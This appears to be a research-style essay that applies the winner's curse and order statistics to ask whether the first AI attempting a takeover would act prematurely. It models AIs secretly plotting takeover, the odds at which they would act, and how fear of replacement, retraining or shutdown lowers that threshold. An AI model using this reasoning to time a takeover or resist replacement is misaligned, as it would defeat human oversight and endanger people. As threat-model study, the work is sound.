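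The two cases differ in whether the other AIs' estimates are relevant. If abilities are independent, one AI's low opinion of its own ability has no bearing on another's, so an AI that learned it was the most optimistic of the ten would have no reason to change its mind. But if all ten are judging the same defences, the other nine estimates are further measurements of those defences, and all of them are less favourable. An AI that could see them would do best to take the average of all ten and multiply it by 10/11, which would leave no error on average. The most optimistic AI goes wrong because it has only its own estimate, which is the most favourable of the ten.

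This is consistent with Bayes' rule. If someone picked one of the ten AIs at random, its corrected estimate would be right on average. But the first AI to act is the most optimistic of the ten, and its own evidence does not include that fact.

If all the AIs face the same unknown difficulty, the most optimistic AI's error grows with the number of AIs. With 100 AIs, it would overestimate by 1.25 even after applying Bayes' rule to its own evidence. If the unknown is instead each AI's own ability, these abilities are independent, and the prior is right, the average error is zero for any number of AIs.

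A real AI would probably be uncertain about both. If *c* is the share of the prior variance that comes from the common difficulty, the most optimistic of ten AIs overestimates its chances by an average of

1.54 × *c* / (2√(2 − *c*))

This gives an overestimate of 0.77 when *c* is 1, zero when *c* is 0, and 0.31 when the common difficulty accounts for half of the variance.

Economists make a similar distinction between auctions. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) defines a common-value auction as one in which the item is worth the same to everyone but bidders have different estimates of its worth. In a private-value auction, bidders know what the item is worth to themselves but not what it is worth to others. Many sales mix the two. Someone may want a painting to look at, which is a private value, and also to resell, which depends on a common value. An AI's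 ability is like a private value because it belongs to one AI, though the AI may not know it for certain.

The winner's curse belongs to the common-value part. According to EconPort, a teaching site on economics, careful bidders correct for it by assuming that their own estimate is the highest and discounting accordingly. In Kagel and Levin's experiments, each estimate is equally likely to be anywhere within a distance *ε* of the true value. Except near the ends of the range of possible values, the highest of *n* estimates is too high by *ε*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) on average. That is 60% of the largest possible error with four bidders and 75% with seven, and it would be 98% with 100.

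Several of the unknowns in a takeover would be much the same for every AI. They include how soon people would notice, how well governments would cooperate, how long power stations and chip factories could run without human workers, and whether a new technology such as Yudkowsky's molecular machines would work as hoped. Others are specific to each AI, such as how well it can break into computers and deceive people, how many copies of itself it can run, and how closely its developer watches it.

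McCluskey's point about feedback applies mostly to the common unknowns, because an AI can learn about its own skills from ordinary work and tests. The remaining uncertainty is therefore likely to be mostly about common difficulties, for which applying Bayes' rule to the AI's own evidence is not enough. This makes the selection effect harder to escape than if AIs were mainly unsure of their own skills.

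Copies of the same model have the same skills, so their ability is also a common unknown. If an unlucky line of reasoning leads one copy to conclude that the model is brilliant at deception, the other copies' lower estimates are evidence that this conclusion is wrong.

### Oil leases

Companies bidding for drilling rights have had to estimate the same unknown value, with a lot of money at stake. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, were the first to discuss the winner's curse in print, in 1971. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reviews their evidence. The engineers reported that oil companies, which had bought leases in the Gulf of Mexico by sealed bids, had earned less there since 1950 than the local credit union would have paid them.

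Their explanation was that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Even if its estimates are right on average for all the tracts it bids on, they will be too high for the ones it wins. Oren and Williams (1975), in *On Competitive Bidding*, built a formal model of this argument and found that it holds much more generally. Thaler quotes the engineers as saying that a company that won against 50 others should feel "ill."

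Among serious competitors, the highest bid was commonly five to ten times the lowest. In a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. For 77% of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up.

Later studies disagreed about whether the companies had lost money. Walter Mead and colleagues examined 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969 and found that the average lease lost about $192,000 in present value and only 22% made a profit. Kenneth Hendricks and colleagues, using different assumptions about oil prices and interest rates, found that the companies had made money. But they also calculated that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more if they had lowered all their bids by a constant proportion. Texaco's most profitable bids would have been 15% of what it actually bid.

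Thaler distinguishes two versions of the curse that help make sense of this disagreement. In the stronger version, the winner pays more than the prize is worth. In the milder one, the winner still profits, but less than it expected.

A premature takeover attempt corresponds to the stronger version. In the milder version, the AI overestimates its chances but would have made the attempt even if it had known its real chances.

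Kagel and Levin warn against reading too much into the oil data. In early Gulf sales, winning bidders lost money on average when there were seven or more bidders, which fits the winner's curse. But most tracts attracted fewer than six bids, so the companies may have corrected properly for the number of rivals they expected and then faced more on some tracts. Some economists also suspected that oil companies complained about the curse to persuade their rivals to bid less. An AI that did not know how many rivals it had could likewise correct too little.

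### Jars of coins

In a laboratory auction, the researchers know what the prize is worth. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) reports 48 auctions with 419 business students in 12 classes at Boston University. The students bid on jars of coins and on paper clips to which the researchers had assigned a value. They did not know that every lot was worth $8. They also estimated the value of each lot, with $2 for the best estimate, and gave a range that they were 90% sure contained it. The researchers told them how many people they were bidding against, in groups of 4 to 26.

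The students' average estimate was $5.13, well below the true value, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the winners lost $2.01 on average. A group that underestimates the prize can therefore still produce a winner who overpays. Similarly, evidence that AI systems underrate themselves on average would not rule out an overconfident first mover.

The students barely allowed for the danger, lowering their bids by only about three cents for each extra dollar in the width of their 90% range. The number of rivals had no significant effect on their bids. But the average winning bid rose by $3.61 for each extra dollar of uncertainty about a lot and by 18 cents for each extra bidder. As in Smith and Winkler's example, the amount of error mattered more than the number of competitors.

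These estimates are rough, because the two factors together explained only about 18% of the variation in winning bids, and a few greatly inflated bids strongly affected them. For the first takeover attempt, though, a few badly mistaken AIs would matter more than the typical one. A more serious limitation is that the students had no practice and did not learn the results until the end.

### How much experience helps

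Kagel and Levin gave bidders practice and feedback. In each round, the experimenters drew the value of an item at random from a known range and gave each bidder a private estimate within a known distance of it. The highest bidder won the item and paid what they had bid. Afterwards, everyone saw all the bids, the estimates and the true value. Bidders started with some cash, and those who lost it all had to stop.

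*First-Price Common Value Auctions* (Kagel, Levin and colleagues, 1989) studied beginners, and *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1986) studied people who had already been in at least one such experiment. The table compares the winners' results with what fully rational bidders would have earned. The last column gives the share of highest bids that exceeded the item's expected value, given that the bidder had the highest estimate. Someone who won with such bids would lose money on average.

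| Bidders | Average profit per auction | Profit with rational bidding | Highest bids that were too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginners, first nine auctions | −$2.57 | $1.90 | 82% |
| Some experience, 3–4 bidders | $4.32 | $7.48 | 19% |
| Some experience, 6–7 bidders | −$0.54 | $4.82 | 54% |

About 40% of the beginners went bankrupt. People with some experience did well in small groups but lost money again in larger ones. They had learned roughly how much to lower their bids against two or three rivals, but not why. With more rivals, they bid more aggressively when they should have been more cautious. The same could happen with rival AIs. More rivals would increase the pressure to move first, but would also give the most optimistic AI a reason to distrust its estimate.

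The overbidding seems to have been mostly a mistake. Robert Hansen and John Lott pointed out that people who cannot lose more than their starting cash have good reason to take risks, but Kagel and Levin replied that almost all the bidders had enough cash to make overbidding unprofitable. This reason to take risks would also lead to more aggressive bidding in small groups than in large ones, and the opposite happened. Barry Lind and Charles Plott largely confirmed the results in auctions where bankruptcy was almost impossible. An AI with little to lose, however, might have a real reason to gamble.

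Bidders overbid less when they had information about other people's estimates. In the 1986 experiment, Kagel and Levin sometimes announced the lowest private estimate before the bidding. If everyone bids rationally, this should raise the price, because most bidders have already allowed for the possibility that their own estimate is the highest and will find the news better than they expected. In the larger groups, the announcement lowered the seller's revenue by $1.79 per auction, although the theory predicted a rise of $1.78. Kagel and Levin think it made the most optimistic bidders realise that they had estimated too high.

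Seeing the prices at which rivals dropped out, as bidders can in a rising-price auction, also helped a little. Beginners in groups of seven lost an average of $1.80 in such auctions, compared with $3.75 in sealed-bid auctions with the same range of error. AIs considering a takeover would have less information, because they might see that no other AI had acted but not how close any had come to acting.

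People who had taken part in several experiments rarely bid too high to break even, but they still bid too aggressively. In one set of sealed-bid auctions, groups of four earned about half of what rational bidders would have earned, and groups of seven earned about a fifth. Part of the improvement came from the worst bidders going bankrupt and leaving. A commenter on McCluskey's post expected badly calibrated AIs to be weeded out in a similar way.

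What people learned in one setting often did not help them in another. Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, found that construction firm managers who bid for contracts as part of their job did no better than students. The researchers thought the managers had learned rules of thumb for their own industry that did not help in the laboratory. Harrison and List (2007), in *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments*, likewise found that experienced traders avoided the curse in familiar roles but often suffered from it in unfamiliar ones.

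Thaler describes an even less encouraging result from an experiment by Sheryl Weiner and colleagues, in which 69 business students acted as a company trying to buy another. The target's value was equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share, and it would be worth 50% more to the buyer. Only the seller knew the value, and the seller accepted any offer at or above it. If the seller accepted an offer of $60, the company was therefore worth $30 on average to the seller and $45 to the buyer. Any positive offer would lose money on average for the same reason, so the best choice was not to bid. After 20 rounds with money at stake and full feedback, only five of the 69 students had learned to bid a dollar or less.

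The best evidence that experience reduces the winner's curse comes from people who repeated nearly the same task and saw the right answer after each round. An AI might learn faster than the students did, but it could not repeat a takeover attempt in this way.

The size of the losses in these auctions may not carry over to an AI either, because the bidders were uncertain about an amount of money and an AI would be uncertain about a probability. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compared the two in auctions that were otherwise strategically equivalent. People bid significantly less when the unknown common to all bidders was a probability, so the experiments with jars of coins may exaggerate how much people would overbid for an uncertain chance of success.

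## How large the error of the first mover is

An AI considering a takeover would have to estimate its chance of success. Its error can't always be expressed as a fixed number of percentage points, because adding ten points to 95% gives an impossible 105%. Log-odds avoid this problem. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 99% becomes 4.60. An error of +1 in log-odds multiplies the odds by 2.72, which makes a true chance of 20% look like 40% and a true chance of 50% look like 73%.

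### A hundred AIs that wait for 80%

Suppose again, with invented numbers, that the true chance of a successful takeover rises slowly and equally for all AIs, and that each acts as soon as it estimates the chance at 80%. Each AI's estimate has a fixed error, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1 in log-odds.

As before, the AI with the largest upward error acts first. It acts when its estimated log-odds of success reach 1.39, an 80% chance, so the true log-odds at that point are 1.39 minus its error. With 100 AIs, the largest error averages 2.51, which leaves true log-odds of −1.12, or about a 25% chance of success.

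The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of AIs and for a threshold of 99%. Each true chance is for a first mover whose error equals the average largest error.

| Number of AIs | Average largest error, in standard deviations | True chance, 80% threshold | True chance, 99% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 63% | 98% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 56% | 97% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 46% | 96% |
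| 100 | 2.51 | 25% | 89% |
| 500 | 3.04 | 16% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 14% | 79% |

The largest error varies between groups of AIs. In nine out of ten groups of 100 AIs, the first mover's true chance of success would be between 13% and 38%.

With a 99% threshold, the same error in log-odds means that the first mover thinks it is taking a 1% risk of failure when the risk is really 11%. Its attempt is premature but will probably succeed. titotal accepts that AIs that waited until they were 99.999% certain would probably win even if they acted too early, but argues that not every AI would be so cautious, and that one with a lower threshold would act before them.

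### Why more AIs add so little

The average largest error of *N* AIs is

*N* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(*N* − 1) φ(*x*) d*x*

where φ(*x*) is the height of the normal curve at *x* and Φ(*x*) is the probability of an error below *x*. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general version of this formula. Any of the *N* AIs could have the largest error, and the other *N* − 1 must then all have errors below it. The integral has no simple solution, but a computer can evaluate it, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the results for up to 200 draws.

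Going from five AIs to 500 raises the average largest error only from 1.16 to 3.04 standard deviations, because very large errors are rare in a normal distribution. About one error in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the average, one in 741 is more than three, and one in 32,000 is more than four. A group therefore needs about 17 times as many AIs before an error above three standard deviations is as likely as one above two was. Going from three to four takes about 43 times as many.

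苏 (2025), in *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables*, gives a short proof that the average largest error, *M*, is at most √(2 ln *N*). For any positive *t*, exp(*tM*) is at most the average of exp(*t* × the largest error), because the exponential curve bends upwards. That average is at most the sum, over all the AIs, of the average of exp(*t* × the AI's error), which is *N* exp(*t*²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* shows that *M* is at most ln *N*/*t* + *t*/2. This bound is smallest when *t* is √(2 ln *N*), where it also equals √(2 ln *N*). The limit is 3.03 for 100 AIs and 5.26 for a million, compared with actual averages of 2.51 and 4.86.

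In the example, a million AIs with independent errors would bring the first mover's true chance down to 3%. With only 100 AIs, doubling the standard deviation of the errors would bring it down to 2.6%, and halving the standard deviation would raise it to 53%.

### When large errors are less rare

Nobody knows whether AIs' errors about a takeover would follow a normal distribution. If the distribution had heavier tails, meaning that very large errors were more common, the number of AIs would have a larger effect on the first mover's error.

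In the double exponential distribution, for example, errors become about four times rarer with each further standard deviation, however large they already are. If the standard deviation is still 1, the average largest error is 1.12 for five AIs, 3.18 for 100 and 4.80 for 1,000. The first mover's true chance would be 57% with five AIs, almost the same as before, but it would fall from 25% to 14% with 100 AIs and from 14% to 3% with 1,000.

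Other distributions produce much larger errors. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* also simulates the log-normal distribution, which arises when many independent factors multiply. The largest of 10,000 draws from a log-normal distribution is about 22 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.85 for a normal distribution. An AI that estimated how long its preparations would take by multiplying several uncertain numbers might make errors of this kind. titotal says that if estimates varied over orders of magnitude, some foolish AI might attack immediately.

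Heavy tails can also arise when a few AIs judge much worse than the rest. Suppose that 99 AIs have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 and one faulty AI has errors with a standard deviation of 3. The faulty AI would act first about a third of the time, with a true chance of success of around 14%. Otherwise, one of the careful AIs would act first, with a true chance of about 53%. A single average would hide both this difference and how much could be gained by finding and fixing the faulty AI.

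### Errors that AIs share

A simple way to model shared errors is to split each AI's error into a common part, which is the same for all of them, and an individual part. If the correlation between any two AIs' errors is *r*, the error of AI number *i* is

√*r* × *g* + √(1 − *r*) × *u*ᵢ

where *g* is the common part, *u*ᵢ is the individual part, and both have mean zero and standard deviation 1.

The common part raises or lowers all the estimates together, so only the individual parts affect which AI acts first. These are typically √(1 − *r*) times as large as the whole errors. Because the common part averages zero, the average largest error is also √(1 − *r*) times the figure for independent errors. This is a special case of a result in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962).

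For 100 AIs and a threshold of 80%, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Average largest error | Independent AIs with about the same average | First mover's true chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.51 | 100 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 2.17 | 41 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 16 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 6 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 3 | 64% |

A correlation of 0.75 halves the selection error but makes the outcome much harder to predict. The common part of the error could be strongly positive, so that all 100 AIs are too optimistic, or strongly negative. In nine cases out of ten, the first mover's true chance would be between about 21% and 83%, compared with 13% to 38% for independent errors. There would also be about an 8% chance that all 100 AIs underestimated their chances, which practically never happens with independent errors. In that case, even the first attempt would not be premature.

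### How similar AI errors are today

No one has measured the correlation between AIs' judgements of their chances in a takeover, but several studies have measured it for other judgements. In the most similar study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions that had already been resolved. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, even though each model came from a different company.

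That is close to the 0.75 in the table, but it probably overstates how similar the models' misjudgements are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is either 0 or 1. Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters independently misjudge that chance by about 10 percentage points. Both forecasts would be about 50 points too low if the event happens and about 50 points too high if it doesn't. Their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.96 because both include the same outcome. Spiro cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which suggests that the models are more alike than people are, if the human figures were calculated in a comparable way.

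Studies of right and wrong answers find lower correlations. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims. When they used a simple method to read each model's verdict from its internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. In the example with 100 AIs, these correlations would give the first mover a true chance of 35% and 32% respectively. If these figures applied here, greater variety among developers would make little difference to the first mover's error.

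In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify the logical relation between short texts. On one set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.39, the first mover's true chance would be 36%.

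Even this figure may be too low here, because one model can be right and the other wrong even when their estimates are closely related. If the estimates are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.39 between right-or-wrong answers corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6 between the estimates. The first mover's true chance of success would then be about 45%.

Kohli concludes that the nine models provide only about two independent votes. The calculation uses a standard formula for the effective number of independent judges,

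*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

which can never exceed 1/*r*, however many judges there are. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds a similar limit in a panel of 16 AI judges from five families, which was worth about 4.7 independent ones.

These effective numbers describe how much a group gains by averaging its judgements, so using them in the first table would be a mistake. With a correlation of 0.39, averaging the judgements of 100 AIs helps only as much as averaging those of about 2.5 independent ones. But their largest error is as big, on average, as that of about 25 independent AIs. Averaging cannot remove the error the AIs share, so adding judges soon stops helping. Each AI also has its own individual error, and the most optimistic AI is the one with the largest of these 100 errors. Shared errors therefore make a panel of AIs a poor source of independent advice, but they reduce the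 selection effect much less.

The correlation between AIs' errors may grow as AI improves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared 349 models on one of its datasets, found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. If that trend continues, the size of the first mover's error will depend less on selection among AIs and more on what the AIs have in common.

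### A bias that all the AIs have

The correlation between AIs' errors measures only how those errors vary together around their averages, so we can't use it to tell whether AIs are too optimistic on average. For example, if three AIs all overrated their chances by 1 in log-odds on every task, plus some independent noise, the correlation between their errors would be zero.

If *b* is the average overestimate that all the AIs share, the first mover's true log-odds are

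1.39 − *b* − √(1 − *r*) × (average largest error for *N* independent AIs)

The bias does not depend on *N*, so it remains even if there is only one AI. With a bias of 1, a single AI that waited until it estimated an 80% chance of success would act when its true chance was 60%. For the first mover among 100 AIs, the true chance would be 11% if their errors were independent and 30% if the errors had a correlation of 0.75. A bias in the other direction would offset part of the selection error. If all 100 AIs underrated themselves by 1, the first mover's true chance would be 47% with independent errors, still well below the 80% threshold.

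A bias of this size is plausible. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents built on three leading models to estimate the probability that code changes had solved a problem. Their estimates averaged 61% to 77%, but the actual success rates were 22% to 35%. In log-odds, the gaps are about 1.4 to 2.5, and the largest is about as big as the selection error for 100 independent AIs. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found that every model tested overestimated its success on coding tasks.

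Agreement between AIs does not protect against a shared bias. When Kaddour and colleagues asked the three models to predict success or failure before any work had begun, the models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these agreed predictions were correct.

### What counts as one AI

The number of AIs in the first table is the number of separate errors, which can be very different from the number of programs running. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on the legal liability of AI agents, discusses whether seventeen instances of Claude are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. That makes sense for deciding who is responsible, but it gives the wrong number here because seventeen instances with the same aims could each estimate their chances differently, and two AIs from rival companies with quite different aims could make almost the same error.

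titotal counts successive versions, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as different AIs, and so expects the number to be large. But versions of a model can be very similar. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Llama model and a later one that added vision gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

The number of models also overstates the number of independent judges, because many models are adapted from others. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found large family trees of adapted models. Models in the same family tended to have similar descriptions and technical details, though the study did not compare their errors.

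Which company made a model is also an unreliable guide to how different its forecasts will be. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen et al., 2026) compared five models' forecasts on 113 questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts, though they come from three different companies. Grok 4 and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained further for forecasting differed more. Further training can therefore make a model's forecasts more distinctive than coming from a different company does.

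Copies of one model differ least, but they still differ, because a model chooses its words partly at random and small numerical differences between runs can change its answer. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for AI in the German public sector, three models scored the same pieces of text. When one of them repeated the task ten times, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with 0.10 to 0.22 between models. Since variance is the square of the standard deviation, chance differences between runs accounted for very roughly 5% to 20% of the variation. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that they accounted for 11% to 34% when models suggested uses for plastic bottles.

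Suppose that five models with independent errors each run 1,000 copies, and that 10% of the variance in the errors comes from the individual run. The largest of the 5,000 errors is 2.14 on average, about the same as for 38 independent AIs, and the first mover's true chance is 32%. That chance would be 56% if each model ran only once, and 9% if all 5,000 copies were independent. With 1,000 copies of each model and a third of the variance coming from the individual run, it would be 19%. The largest error among a thousand copies of a model can therefore be considerably larger than the error of a single copy, though much smaller than if the copies were independent.

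This example also assumes that each copy can act on its own estimate. If a thousand copies pooled their estimates before acting, the chance differences would mostly cancel out, and the five models would behave much like five AIs.

### Asking the same AI again

A single AI can create a selection effect by itself if it estimates its chance of success many times and acts the first time the estimate is high enough. Only the part of its error that changes between estimates contributes to this effect. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 estimates while its true chance stays about the same, and 10% of the variance in its errors is new each time. Its highest estimate will be too high by 1.03 in log-odds on average. An AI that waited for an estimate of 80% would therefore act at a true chance of about 59%. If a third of the variance were new each time, the true chance would be 38%.

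The AI could avoid this by averaging all its estimates instead of acting on the highest, but only if it remembers the earlier ones. An agent that starts each session with no memory of previous sessions may not know that it has already considered and rejected the plan 999 times.

If the true chance of success rises slowly, AIs also have more occasions to reconsider at each level of ability, and so more chances to make an unusually optimistic estimate while a takeover is still unlikely to succeed. But Aitchison and colleagues found that a second forecast from the same model closely tracked the first, which suggests that an AI that reconsidered every hour would add little new error.

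### Differences in ability

Now suppose the 100 AIs also differ in ability, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, that their abilities all rise together, and that ability and error are independent. An AI's estimate then differs from the average AI's true log-odds by the sum of its ability and its error, both measured from the average.

This sum has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the largest of the 100 sums is 3.55 on average. Ability and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average, and the first mover overestimates its log-odds by 1.77. It acts when the average AI would have a 10% chance of success and its own true chance is 40%. If all the AIs were equally able, the first mover's true chance would be 25%.

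The first mover is unlikely to be the most able AI in the group. When the first mover acts, the most able of the 100 has a true chance of success of about 59% on average, but is usually still waiting because its own estimate is below 80%. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* reports how strongly two traits must correlate for the same member of a group to be likely to rank first in both. In a group of 100, an even chance requires a correlation of about 0.91. Estimates would correlate that strongly with ability only if ability varied about 2.2 times as much as the error in the estimates.

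In this example, the first attempt is more likely to succeed if AIs that forecast poorly are also worse at taking over, as titotal expects them to be. A weak AI has to wait longer for its estimate to reach 80%, which partly cancels its optimism. If the correlation between ability and error is −0.5 and the two vary equally, the first mover's true chance rises to 53%. But weakness and overconfidence make an early failure more likely if weak AIs exist long before strong ones, as in titotal's model.

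### titotal's simulations

titotal's simulations, published in January 2024, are about time instead of probability. In the simplest version, 1,000 AIs are secretly plotting against humanity, and each needs 10 years' worth of resources for a good chance of victory, such as 80%. They don't know this figure. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years, and each AI attacks when its own estimated time is up. titotal calls the models illustrative and warns against treating them as serious predictions.

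The first attack most often came after about 3.8 years, which matches the formula for the largest error. The largest of 1,000 errors is most likely to be 3.1 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of two years, an error that size brings the attack forward from year 10 to about year 3.8. The average largest error is slightly higher, at 3.24 standard deviations, so the average first attack would come at about 3.5 years.

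With 10 AIs, titotal found that the first attack was most likely to come at 7.5 years. The formula gives about 7.2, which is close enough, since titotal probably read the value off a graph. The first attack comes on time only if no AI underestimates the time it needs. The chance of that is one in 1,024 with 10 AIs and one in eight with three. With three AIs, titotal thought the first attack was equally likely to be on time or at least four years early. The formula gives only about a 7% chance that it is that early, roughly half the chance that it is on time.

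These results depend heavily on the assumption that each AI makes one estimate at the start and never revises it. An AI that expected to be ready after 3.8 years would have plenty of time to notice that its preparations were going slowly. If such feedback halved the errors before anyone attacked, the average first attack among 1,000 AIs would come at 6.8 years instead of 3.5. A correlation of 0.75 between the AIs' errors would have the same effect on the average.

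The simulation also doesn't calculate whether the attack fails. An AI that attacks after 3.8 years has 38% of the preparation it needs, but its chance of success could be almost zero or substantial, depending on how the chance grows with preparation. In the log-odds example, the chance of success with 1,000 AIs is 14%, though this also depends on assumptions about the size of the errors.

titotal's second version releases the AIs one after another over five years. The first AIs need 10 years to prepare and misjudge this with a standard deviation of three years. The last ones need only one year, and the standard deviation of their errors is also one year. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came 1.7 years after the start, and the median attack was 7.6 years too early. The order-statistics table cannot check this directly because the AIs are no longer alike, but the same reasoning can.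 If there are 1,000 AIs, released at even intervals and improving at a steady rate, the median comes out at about 1.7 years as well.

The first attacker in this version is usually an early AI with an error of almost three standard deviations. Since the standard deviation is nearly three years, the AI thinks it is almost ready when it has hardly begun. The better AIs arrive too late to affect the result, so most of the 7.6 years comes from the assumption that early AIs misjudge a ten-year task this badly.

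A well-prepared AI acts first in only one of the versions titotal describes. In that version, AIs are released over 50 years, the time an AI needs to prepare falls from 100 years to one, and the standard deviation of the errors falls from 10 years to a tenth of a year. An early AI with an error of three standard deviations still waits until about year 70. The last AIs appear in year 50, need one year, and estimate this almost exactly, so they attack around year 51. When titotal reduces the initial time from 100 years to 70, the first attack is premature again, because an early AI with the same error attacks around year 40, before the last AIs appear.

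titotal concludes that a prepared AI can act first only if capabilities improve quickly and the initial errors are not too large. titotal considers this unlikely, and adds that the long wait would give people more time to discover the plots.

But the scenario doesn't need 50 years. Dividing every figure in it by ten leaves the order of attacks unchanged, so a well-prepared AI still acts first. The releases then take five years and the first AIs need 10 years to prepare, as in the version where the first attack came 7.6 years too early. However, early AIs now misjudge the time by about one year instead of three, and the last AIs need about five weeks instead of a year and know this almost exactly. So even when progress is fast, the first attempt could come from an AI that is ready, if early AIs misjudge their preparation time by a tenth rather than a third.

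## Why an AI might act at low odds

The most optimistic of many AIs acts early because it overestimates its odds. But an AI may also knowingly accept bad odds, like the AGI in the earlier example that gambles on a 1% chance because it has little to gain by waiting.

### The threshold rule

Let *S* be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, *F* the value of a failed attempt, and *W* the value of waiting, which includes the chance to try later. If the probability of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* on average. The AI does better to act when this is more than *W*, which happens when

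*p* > (*W* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

The right-hand side is the AI's action threshold. If success is worth 100 and failure 0, the threshold is 80% when waiting is worth 80, and 20% when waiting is worth 20. If waiting is worth no more than failing, perhaps because the AI expects its developers to delete it either way, the threshold is zero and any chance of success is worth taking.

We therefore can't tell from a failed attempt alone whether an AI misjudged its odds or knowingly accepted them. A record of the AI's reasoning would be better evidence, as would learning that its developers had planned to shut it down the following week.

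The philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks these values down in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. *W* depends on how satisfied the AI would be with its best option short of a takeover. *S* depends on how much it values the power it would gain (its ambition) and on its inhibitions about what it would have to do to gain that power, such as lying or killing. *F* depends on how much it dislikes the outcomes of a failed attempt.

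In a later essay, Carlsmith applies much the same framework to an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but she would have to live in hiding afterwards. Using invented numbers, suppose the money is worth 60 to her if she has to hide, and her dislike of lying and stealing subtracts 20. Getting caught is worth −100 and keeping her job is worth 10. Her threshold is then 110/140, or 79%, so she doesn't steal. If she were about to lose her job and valued that at −40, her threshold would be 43% and she would steal, even though her chance of success would still be 50%.

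Carlsmith assumes that the AI's view of its chances is "at least decently well-calibrated", so his framework explains deliberate gambles but not the mistakes that the selection effect explains. A real population of AIs could produce both. An AI acts when its estimate of its chances reaches its threshold, the lowest odds it will accept, so it will act sooner if its estimate is too high or its threshold is low. Suppose that thresholds and errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed in log-odds, and that the standard deviation of thresholds is twice that of errors. Then, on average, error accounts for only a fifth of the difference between the first AI to act and a typical one, and willingness to accept worse odds accounts for the rest.

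### What ambition does and doesn't explain

Many arguments for AI risk begin with the claim that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power. Carlsmith thinks that getting from this claim to an actual takeover attempt depends heavily on assuming that takeover would be very easy. If the chance of success is close to 100%, the AI can ignore the consequences of failure, and even a slight preference for having taken over is enough to motivate an attempt. Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that takes over the world to keep checking that it has made one paperclip makes sense only if takeover involves almost no effort or risk. At a 10% chance of success, with failure worth 0 and success worth 100, the AI acts only if waiting is worth less than 10. An AI that has already made its paperclip has very little to gain from trying at those odds.

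An extremely ambitious AI might seem willing to act at almost any odds. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines a model that could make at most a dozen paperclips during training, or 10^70 if it later escaped and took part in a takeover. Even a tiny chance of making 10^70 would be worth more to that model than a dozen.

That comparison explains why the model would aim at a takeover at some point, but not why it would try today. If the model has an 80% chance of success next year, waiting is worth 80% of 10^70 paperclips, so trying today is better only if its chance of success now is above 80%, however large the prize is. For an AI that values only a takeover and gets nothing from failure, this threshold is its chance of succeeding later. If it also has only a one in four chance of lasting until then with its aims intact, the threshold falls to 20%. Such an AI gambles at low odds when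 it expects its later chances to be even lower.

### Replacement, retraining and discovery

A newer model may replace an AI before the AI is ready to attempt a takeover. In an essay on rivalry between AIs, titotal imagines a version of an AI that wants blue paperclips and a successor that wants red ones. The successor has fewer bugs and more training data, so the older version will probably lose unless it acts first. Early test builds are under the most pressure to act, because developers are almost certain to change them.

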